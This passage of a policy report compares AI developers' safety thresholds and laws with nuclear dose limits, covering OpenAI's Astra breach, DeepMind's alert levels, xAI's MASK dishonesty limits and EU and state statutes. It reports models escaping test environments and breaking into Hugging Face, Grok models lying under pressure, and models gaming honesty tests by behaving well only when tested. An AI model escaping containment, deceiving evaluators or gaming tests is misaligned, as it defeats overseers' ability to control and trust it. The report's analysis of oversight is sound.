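The incident also showed that a model could do real damage without being designated Critical, the level at which OpenAI's strictest rules on development apply. OpenAI had never given a model that designation before Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A capability threshold cannot trigger the right safeguards if the developer has misjudged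 the capability. Fukushima's dose limits failed in the same way when dosimeters missed the iodine that workers had inhaled.

After the incident, OpenAI adopted a trigger based on what a model does. If monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The NRC's 15-minute rule for reactor operators similarly requires action when there is doubt. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it uses to run the monitored models.

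OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after monitors found that a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. By November, OpenAI's system paused work automatically if a model reached the internet, and staff could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. On 18 November, EconoTimes also reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped test environments, and that the state wanted a court to order safeguards.

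### Astra's release under the 2023 and 2025 rules

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to lower Astra's risk rating to Medium before releasing it. It might have managed this for ordinary users, if the safeguards blocked nearly all serious attacks. Releasing the advanced capabilities to testers would have been harder to justify, because the testers can still use most of what made the model dangerous. But the framework listed limiting access to trusted people as a possible way to reach Medium, so OpenAI might have been able to justify this release too. OpenAI no longer grades models with their safeguards on, and its published results don't show whether Astra would have reached Medium.

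Astra's development fits the 2023 rules less well. OpenAI had promised that by the time a model reached Critical, there would be enough safeguards to bring it back to High. With Astra, OpenAI introduced the strictest security and full monitoring only after it suspected that the model was already at Critical. It did not get the six months of warning described in the framework's example.

The 2023 definition of Critical gives OpenAI a possible defence. OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities matches the part of the threshold about finding unknown flaws, but in 2023 that part required success across all software. Under the 2023 text, Astra might have scored only High, unless it also met the unchanged condition about carrying out new attacks from a broad goal. A High score would have allowed OpenAI to continue development, but not to release the model until its score was reduced to Medium.

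The 2025 condition for release is easier to meet. It required OpenAI to judge that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that they did.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt development depends on how one reads it. The framework calls for a halt until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. It could argue that it met the requirement by announcing those controls on 7 August, so a full halt was unnecessary. It could also point out that it had not yet designated Astra Critical.

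The argument about the designation is the weaker of the two. The framework requires OpenAI to add safeguards during development for any model that it forecasts will reach Critical, even without certainty. A list of controls for one model is also not a standard. For High models, the framework has two pages of required security practices that staff could apply to any model. OpenAI has published no equivalent for Critical, and a critic could reasonably argue that development should have stopped until it did.

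OpenAI therefore acted on the threshold, somewhat to its own disadvantage, but did not follow the text exactly. A strict halt might have done little good if it had also stopped staff from building and testing the safeguards. The 2023 version avoided this problem by exempting work that made a model safer, and OpenAI could have written the same exemption into the 2025 rule. Instead, it decided how much work to halt when the model was already waiting for release.

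### The preparedness team

On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share offering.

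OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin observed that both sides described the same arrangement, with responsibility divided by subject.

The disagreement is mostly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. The 2023 framework gave a named Preparedness team specific duties, including reporting monthly on all the risks together and searching for dangers not yet listed. Breaking up that team without transferring those duties would have violated the framework. The 2025 version does not name the team and assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the safety organisation, so OpenAI could reorganise the work without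 violating it.

Specialists in each subject may be better at testing for dangers in their own field, but they can more easily miss a danger that crosses fields, such as a model using its cyber skills to escape a test. Jain could coordinate their work, though OpenAI did not publicly identify her as responsible for it until responding to the report.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release. Axios reported that a rewrite was already under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI wanted safety documentation before any further large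 reinforcement learning run and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards must now pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. The post was the closest OpenAI had come to replacing the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI did not present it as a new version. The April 2025 version was still in force in early December. OpenAI had published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026 but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

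Staff, regulators and the public still have to judge Critical models by a document that lacks a Critical standard. The delay is understandable, since a hurried rewrite could be worse than none and OpenAI had changed its practice in the meantime. Japan also took years after Fukushima to settle its permanent rules for emergency workers, but it had a published limit during that time.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still organises its assessment by the fields of April 2025. Both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*. GPT-6.2 Astra is also High in self-improvement, meaning that its effect on OpenAI's research is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. For models rated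 High in self-improvement, the framework requires only stronger security.

Critical in self-improvement means fully automated AI research. One sign would be that OpenAI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. In the framework's example the interval falls to four weeks, which implies

4 weeks × 5 = 20 weeks

at the earlier pace. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires only a doubling, which would reduce 20 weeks to 10, although the two companies measure progress from different baselines. If an OpenAI model reaches Critical in self-improvement, the framework again tells the company to halt development until it has specified the safeguards.

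## Numerical trigger values at Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI did not publish the test scores that would place a model at Critical. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published two numerical limits for its Grok models. Six days later it reported that a new model exceeded one of them, and it released the model anyway. By the end of June 2026 it had removed both limits. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, uses alert thresholds similar to the lower settings on a reactor alarm, but its safety framework does not give their values.

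### Critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's main capability thresholds are its critical capability levels. Staff define each one by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and working out the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, contains five of these levels.

| Area | A model reaches the level if it | Recommended security |
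|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at that scale | Level 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with harm at that scale | Level 2+ |
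| AI research: acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's scale for protecting model weights. The plus sign means extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

None of the five definitions contains a number. The February 2025 version had one for cyberattacks, a roughly tenfold cut in what a high-impact attack costs. Nobody could have measured that cut precisely, but experts would have been estimating the same quantity. They can disagree about what "severe scale" means before they look at any evidence. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires a doubling of the pace of progress, while Google DeepMind's requires a substantial acceleration.

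Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons. Another covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that they would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic and OpenAI used the same phrase to explain precautionary determinations, but Google DeepMind made it part of the level's definition, so doubt alone is enough for a model to reach the level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security but found the new section on governance thin.

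### Alert thresholds

A developer that waits until a model reaches a critical level has no time left to build safeguards. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to notice when a model was approaching that level. An alert threshold is the point at which these evaluations, perhaps combined with expert opinion, suggest that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

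How far below the critical level the alert has to be depends on how fast models improve and how often staff test them. Suppose that experts would place a model at the critical level if it scored 80% on a hacking test, that scores rise by 4 points a month, and that staff carry out a full assessment every three months. The alert then has to be at or below

80 − (4 × 3) = 68%.

If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, Google DeepMind has to lower the alert to 56% or test every six weeks, and the framework allows for both responses. These figures are invented because the framework contains no real ones. It places the alerts "marginally earlier" than the critical levels and doesn't fix the interval between assessments. Staff must assess a new model before its first external release, and a later version only if it has improved enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

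After an alert, staff estimate how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. But if they decide the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

That is reasonable if the alarm was too sensitive. A hacking test may turn out to be easier than its designers thought, and an alarm that goes off for every model gives staff no useful information. But a company under pressure to release a model would describe its decision in the same words. Google DeepMind could raise an alert threshold tenfold without anyone outside the company knowing, whereas Norway's herders knew that the limit for reindeer meat had risen by that much.

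### What happens at a critical level

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it widely releases a model at a critical level for misuse. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may consider whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic also allow competitors' models to be considered in this way.

The security levels are recommendations. Google DeepMind may decide that less security is adequate, for example because other companies apply the same level to similar models, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It also argues that some protections have little benefit unless the whole industry adopts them. The framework requires safeguards against misuse for release outside the company but not for further development, so it has no equivalent of OpenAI's instruction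 to halt work on a Critical model.

Google DeepMind aims to tell the appropriate government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework does not require the company to announce that a model has reached an alert threshold.

### A comparison with an action level below a dose limit

A nuclear plant can use an action level to keep workers under a dose limit in much the same way. Take an American plant, where a worker may receive 50 mSv a year. If a repair gives each person at most 5 mSv a week and supervisors need two weeks to train a replacement, they should call for one when a worker reaches

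50 − (5 × 2) = 40 mSv.

This margin is reliable because the action level and the limit are on the same scale, and because the dose stops rising when the worker leaves the area. Google DeepMind has neither advantage. Its alert may be a test score, while the critical level is described in words, so the distance between them is a matter of opinion. A single training run may also add more capability than anyone forecast.

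American reactor operators leave a far wider margin in an emergency, when the projected dose can jump. They declare an alert at a hundredth of the usual evacuation dose. AI capabilities seem more like the dose in an emergency than the dose in the repair job, so "marginally earlier" looks like a thin margin. Frequent testing could partly make up for that.

The two fields also differ in who sets the upper limit. A plant that finds its 40 mSv action level too cautious can raise it to 45 mSv, but it cannot change the legal limit of 50 mSv. Google DeepMind sets both the alert threshold and the critical level itself.

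### xAI's two limits

In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework with placeholders for its limits. One was for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses. The draft gave the limit as "X% (e.g. 15%)" and listed the average score of expert virologists as 22.1%.

xAI's finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, had no limit for that test. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day, reported that Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions with its safeguards removed. xAI may have meant the 15% for a model with its safeguards on, which would answer fewer questions. Both limits that xAI adopted restrict how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do.

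xAI set two limits, which it called its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an in-house biology and chemistry set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. A model that fails to meet either limit should therefore not be deployed.

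For each of MASK's 1,000 questions, testers put the model in a situation where lying would be useful and record its answer. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. An answer counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and the answer explicitly contradicts it, so a model can lower its score by dodging the question as well as by telling the truth. A model that lied on 499 of the 1,000 questions would meet xAI's limit.

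Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%, below xAI's limit of 1 in 2. The model was already on sale when xAI published the limit, and xAI did not have to change the model to meet it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI had released it in July without a safety report. The Federal Radiation Council also considered what nuclear operators could easily meet when it set its thyroid guide, but it had medical evidence as well. xAI gave no reason for choosing 1 in 2.

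### The Grok models' scores

| Model and date of results | Dishonesty on MASK (limit: under 50%) | Harmful requests of all kinds answered | Restricted biology and chemistry queries (limit: under 5% answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | 0% | No figure |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | 0% | No figure |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | 0% | No figure |
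| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | 7% with reasoning, 5% without | Filter missed 3% in biology, 0% in chemistry |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | 0% | No figure |
| Grok 4.5, 2026 | 0.67%, on a regraded test | 1.1% | 2.1% in biology, 3.3% in chemistry not refused |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.9%, on a regraded test | 0.93% | 0% in both |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that the model was more dishonest than Grok 4 but did not mention the limit. xAI thought its safety training might be partly to blame, because it had taught the model to answer anything that did not show clear criminal intent. It saw no serious concern, since people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant.

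A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, replied that the framework's limit applied regardless of a model's use. The post is right about the text, and the excuse is also weak because a programming agent that falsely reports that its code passed every test can do a lot of damage. xAI could have exempted specialised models when it wrote the framework less than a week earlier.

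Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a short instruction to be truthful cut the model's dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. xAI left the instruction out of the model's standard prompt, leaving developers to add it if they needed a truthful model. The company's framework had described such instructions as one of its safeguards against deception.

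Grok 4.1 passed, but only just. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, the standard error of a 49% score is

√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

The true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 52%. Someone who wanted to be confident that it was below 50% would have to set the trigger at about 47%, and xAI's framework left no such margin.

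### The limit on restricted queries

It is harder to tell whether the models met the limit on restricted biology and chemistry queries. The early model cards reported only how often a model answered harmful requests overall, including those about hacking and drug dealing, and the LessWrong critic noted that xAI had not said whether it met the limit.

Even those general figures were wrong, because xAI later discovered that it had run only the English prompts in a test that covered six languages. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed the mistake and was the first to use all six languages, and the rate with reasoning rose from 0% to 7%. The mistake may not explain the whole increase, since Grok 4.1 might also have done worse than its predecessors in English. Nobody outside xAI could have found the error, because the questions are private.

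For Grok 4.1, xAI also published results for the filter that screens users' biology and chemistry requests. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, which is under the limit. When testers added text designed to fool it, it missed 20%, four times the limit. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so the share of requests answered was probably lower. But the framework did not specify whether the limit covered deliberate attacks, which people who want a weapon are the most likely to try.

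### Two changes to the test and the end of the limits

In December 2025, xAI (2025) rewrote its framework to comply with a new California law and kept both limits. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives the next model a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. It lists Grok 4 at 43%, the same figure as in August 2025, so readers cannot tell whether xAI tested both models in the same way.

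The company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, then changed how it graded the answers. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that the new version, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is fair, because role-play isn't deceit and a test that treats it as deceit will overstate the danger. But Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on the new version, and a limit of 50% is meaningless on a scale where models score about 1%. SpaceXAI could have graded one model both ways to show how much of the fall in scores was due to better behaviour.

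On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework again. The new version contains neither limit and no mention of MASK. It requires xAI to find a model's risks acceptable before release, with a margin of safety, and refers to risk tiers and thresholds without giving any values. The final decision is an overall judgement based on all the evidence. The new version is more thorough in some ways, because it treats cyberattacks as a core risk, where xAI had previously relied on basic refusals, and adds harmful manipulation. xAI did not explain in the document why it had removed the numerical limits.

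Six weeks later SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's "safety thresholds" for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, but the June framework it cited has no figures for these thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the experts' average.

### What a number gains and loses

A numerical limit makes it easier to tell when a company has broken its own rule. Anyone who read xAI's framework and the model card for Grok Code Fast 1 could see that the model's MASK result of 71.9 exceeded the limit of 50. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk can't be checked so simply. Outside researchers could also check xAI's figures, as long as xAI used the standard version of MASK. They can request access to the questions, and Inspect Evals' *MASK* provides software for running the test.

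However, the number may not measure the danger. The LessWrong critic considered xAI's limits nearly meaningless and passing them little evidence of safety. That is harsh but mostly right about MASK, because a model that is truthful under pressure could still help someone make a pathogen, and one that lies in an advertisement may be harmless. The limit on restricted queries is more closely related to a real threat, because it measures whether a safeguard works. But a model just under that limit would still answer about one restricted query in 20, and that one answer could matter much more than the 19 refusals.

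A limit on one behaviour can also draw attention away from others. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, the dishonesty score fell from 43% to 27%, but two rates for which xAI had set no limits rose. Acting as an agent, the model carried out 30% of malicious tasks, up from 14%, and attackers hijacked it in 33% of attempts, up from 2%.

Developers can also train a model towards a test. This does no harm if the model becomes more honest everywhere, and xAI says it trained Grok 4.1 to be honest for that purpose. But a model may learn to recognise the kind of question on the test and behave well only there, much as a worker who leaves a dosimeter in a locker lowers the reading without lowering the dose. *The MASK Benchmark*, the test makers' summary, reports that telling models to be honest improved their scores by about 12%, though they still lied in many cases. A company that added such an instruction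 for the test but left it out of the product would be publishing a misleading score. xAI avoided this with Grok 4 Fast by publishing the worse figure as the main result.

Tests also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that the test no longer distinguishes between them. On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Grok 4 scored 87%, Grok 4.20 scored 91% and Grok 4.6 scored 90%. Yet between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, accuracy at interpreting figures from biology papers rose from 29% to 66%. All three models would have exceeded a trigger at 85% on WMDP, and none would have reached one at 95%, so neither trigger would have registered the improvement in interpreting figures. The sievert doesn't have this problem, because more powerful reactors don't make a dosimeter run out of scale.

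A developer has to replace its tests every so often, and Google DeepMind's private thresholds make that easy. Keeping the questions private also makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data. Keeping the trigger value private is harder to defend, because Google DeepMind's own staff know the value and can still train towards it, while outsiders cannot see when a model has passed it.

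## Legal thresholds for frontier AI

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have set legal thresholds that developers cannot change, unlike the ones Google DeepMind and xAI set for themselves. The legal thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model and, in the three states, also on the developer's revenue. A developer that crosses one mostly has to publish and report information, including a framework of capability thresholds that it still chooses itself. The US government went further in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it had published no threshold for doing so.

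### The American order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the federal government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers had to describe the training, the protection of the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, because a small specialised model might still be dangerous.

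The order required reports but did not require anyone to withhold a model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). The 10²⁶ figure later reappeared in state law.

### The European Union's presumption of systemic risk

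The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, for example because of its abilities or its number of users, and can revise the threshold without new legislation.

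The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act does not specify which abilities require which safeguards, or how much risk is acceptable.

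EU law determines when a developer needs thresholds, but a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 leaves the developer to set them. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance. For each of four dangers (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), a developer that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it must not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable.

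OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to both the Code and California's law. The framework has three tiers for most dangers. For this legal document, OpenAI reused, with little change, thresholds it had already written for itself in its Preparedness Framework. The top tier for cyberattacks repeats the earlier definition of Critical almost word for word, and the second tier for weapons repeats the definition of High, including the comparison with tools available in 2021.

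Harmful manipulation is the only danger without a table of tiers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 but had to address it again because the Code lists manipulation as a danger. The document gives it a short paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This public document is a summary and sets no threshold for manipulation, though the fuller version for EU officials may contain more.

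### California, New York and Illinois

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly the same definitions.

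A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

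All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The laws do not set a probability above which a risk is "material".

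| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
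| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced most of the bill with text from California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. None of the three state laws now bars a developer from releasing a model because of its capabilities, unless the developer's own framework bars the release.

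The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large". In the EU, a company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the EU, California and New York rules as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose risks. That is accurate for most of the paperwork, but the EU also requires developers to reduce the risks and can take a model off the market.

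### Reaching a threshold is not an incident

The deadlines for incidents do not apply when a model reaches a developer's capability threshold. All but one of the events that count as critical safety incidents require harm: a death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or after a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

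In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, but this suspicion alone did not start any deadline under California's incident rules. If OpenAI had assessed the risk of using Astra internally, it would have had to cover the matter in its next confidential summary. It would also have had to cover it in the report that accompanied the release. OpenAI voluntarily told the public within a day. By contrast, an American reactor operator has 15 minutes to declare an emergency once its instruments show that the plant has passed an action level.

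It is harder to say whether California's definition covers the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. That depends largely on whether the models deceived OpenAI, and escaping a test through a security flaw is not necessarily deception.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

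Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is almost five times the EU threshold but less than half the states' threshold. If the developer offers the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. It has no duties under the three state laws, whatever its revenue.

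The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which takes another 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The states count this too, and the total is now

4.8 × 10²⁵ + 6 × 10²⁵ = 1.08 × 10²⁶.

The revenue test now matters.

| Training computation | Developer's revenue last year | Duties in the EU | Duties in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Any | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | None |
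| 1.08 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | The same | Basic facts about the model on release, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| 1.08 × 10²⁶ | $800 million | The same | All of the above, plus a published framework, summaries of risk assessments, confidential reports on internal use and, in Illinois, audits |

The basic facts include the languages a model supports and its intended uses. California would not require a company with $300 million in revenue to publish any capability thresholds, even if it trained one of the most capable models in the world. The legislature deliberately exempted smaller companies to avoid burdening them, but revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

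### Why legislators use computation

A developer can work out the figure before training begins, because it knows how large a model it plans to build and how much data it has. Outsiders can check it by a different route. Suppose the first stage of training used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds), and the chips achieved 40% of their top speed:

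20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.05 million ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵.

An auditor with the chip rental company's records could compare this result with the developer's own estimate, but no such cross-check exists for a judgement that a model would "significantly" help a novice make a weapon.

California wrote these advantages into its law. By January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must aim for simple tests that a developer can apply early and that people outside the company can verify.

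Computation is a much weaker guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. In the example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If that rate had held for the three years after the 2023 order, matching a model from that time at the order's threshold would take only

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

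That is below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover the largest new models but miss smaller ones that can do everything the largest could do a few years earlier. California's legislature acknowledged this problem and wrote that models behind the frontier may eventually need separate legislation.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is a faster way to get under the threshold. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. New York's original act covered distilled models, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, and Mondaq gives the minimum computing cost for coverage as $5 million. The amended act has no such provision.

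Training computation also doesn't reflect what happens after training. A model may solve harder problems if its user gives it better tools or more time to reason. Safeguards don't affect the figure either, so it is the same for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations does not measure harm, and nobody can convert it into a chance of catastrophe. Limits on radioactivity in food are set in becquerels, which do not measure harm either, but these limits work because scientists can convert becquerels into radiation dose.

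These faults would be more serious if a developer that crossed the threshold had to stop selling its model, but the main consequence is that it must examine the model more closely and publish what it finds. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a worse mistake than requiring some testing and paperwork for a harmless one above it. The EU is better prepared for the worse mistake because the Commission can designate a model regardless of how much computation it used.

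### How far developers must keep to their own thresholds

California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that does not comply. New York and Illinois have the same rule. By contrast, no court could enforce the promises made at Seoul in 2024. When xAI reported in August 2025 that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded its limit for dishonesty, critics could object, but the state could not seek a penalty. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek one for a similar result if the model is large enough to count as a frontier model.

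A developer may rewrite its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification. A reactor operator, by comparison, needs the NRC's approval for any change that would make its emergency plan less effective.

A developer can also release a model before the 30 days for publishing a change are up. It could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 9 March and publish the change on 31 March, after customers had used the model for 22 days. It would still have to summarise its risk assessment on the day of release, and it could not mislead anyone about whether it had followed its framework, so a careful reader might notice the change. Developers that sign the EU's Code must send the Commission's AI Office an updated framework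 within five business days of confirming it, though the office does not have to approve it first.

A developer that wants to avoid penalties also has a reason to keep its framework vague. A court can compare a 5% limit on dangerous answers with a test result, but it is much harder to prove that a company did not consider a risk "acceptable". xAI removed its two numerical limits on 30 June 2026. If that was a material change, the company had until 30 July to publish a justification.

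OpenAI designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law and kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it. Only the Preparedness Framework includes the promise to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified the right safeguards. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures sufficiently minimise it.

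This could matter in a case like Astra's. A prosecutor who thought OpenAI had not halted enough of the work would find no such promise in the document that the law requires OpenAI to follow. The prosecutor might still argue that the two frameworks form a single policy, because OpenAI says that together they describe its practices. The prosecutor could also invoke the ban on misleading statements, which applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. Either argument would probably be harder to make than showing that OpenAI had broken a rule in the designated framework.

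OpenAI has sensible reasons for keeping two documents. The laws define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands and applies to models regardless of how much computation was used to train them. A company may also experiment more freely with a policy it can't be fined for breaking. But a reader who wants to know which of OpenAI's promises a state can enforce has to read both documents and the law.

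### What the Illinois audits will cover

According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an earlier draft of the state's bill would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires only that developers describe how they use outside assessors, so Illinois became the first state to require an independent yearly audit. Latham & Watkins say this requirement has no counterpart in California or New York.

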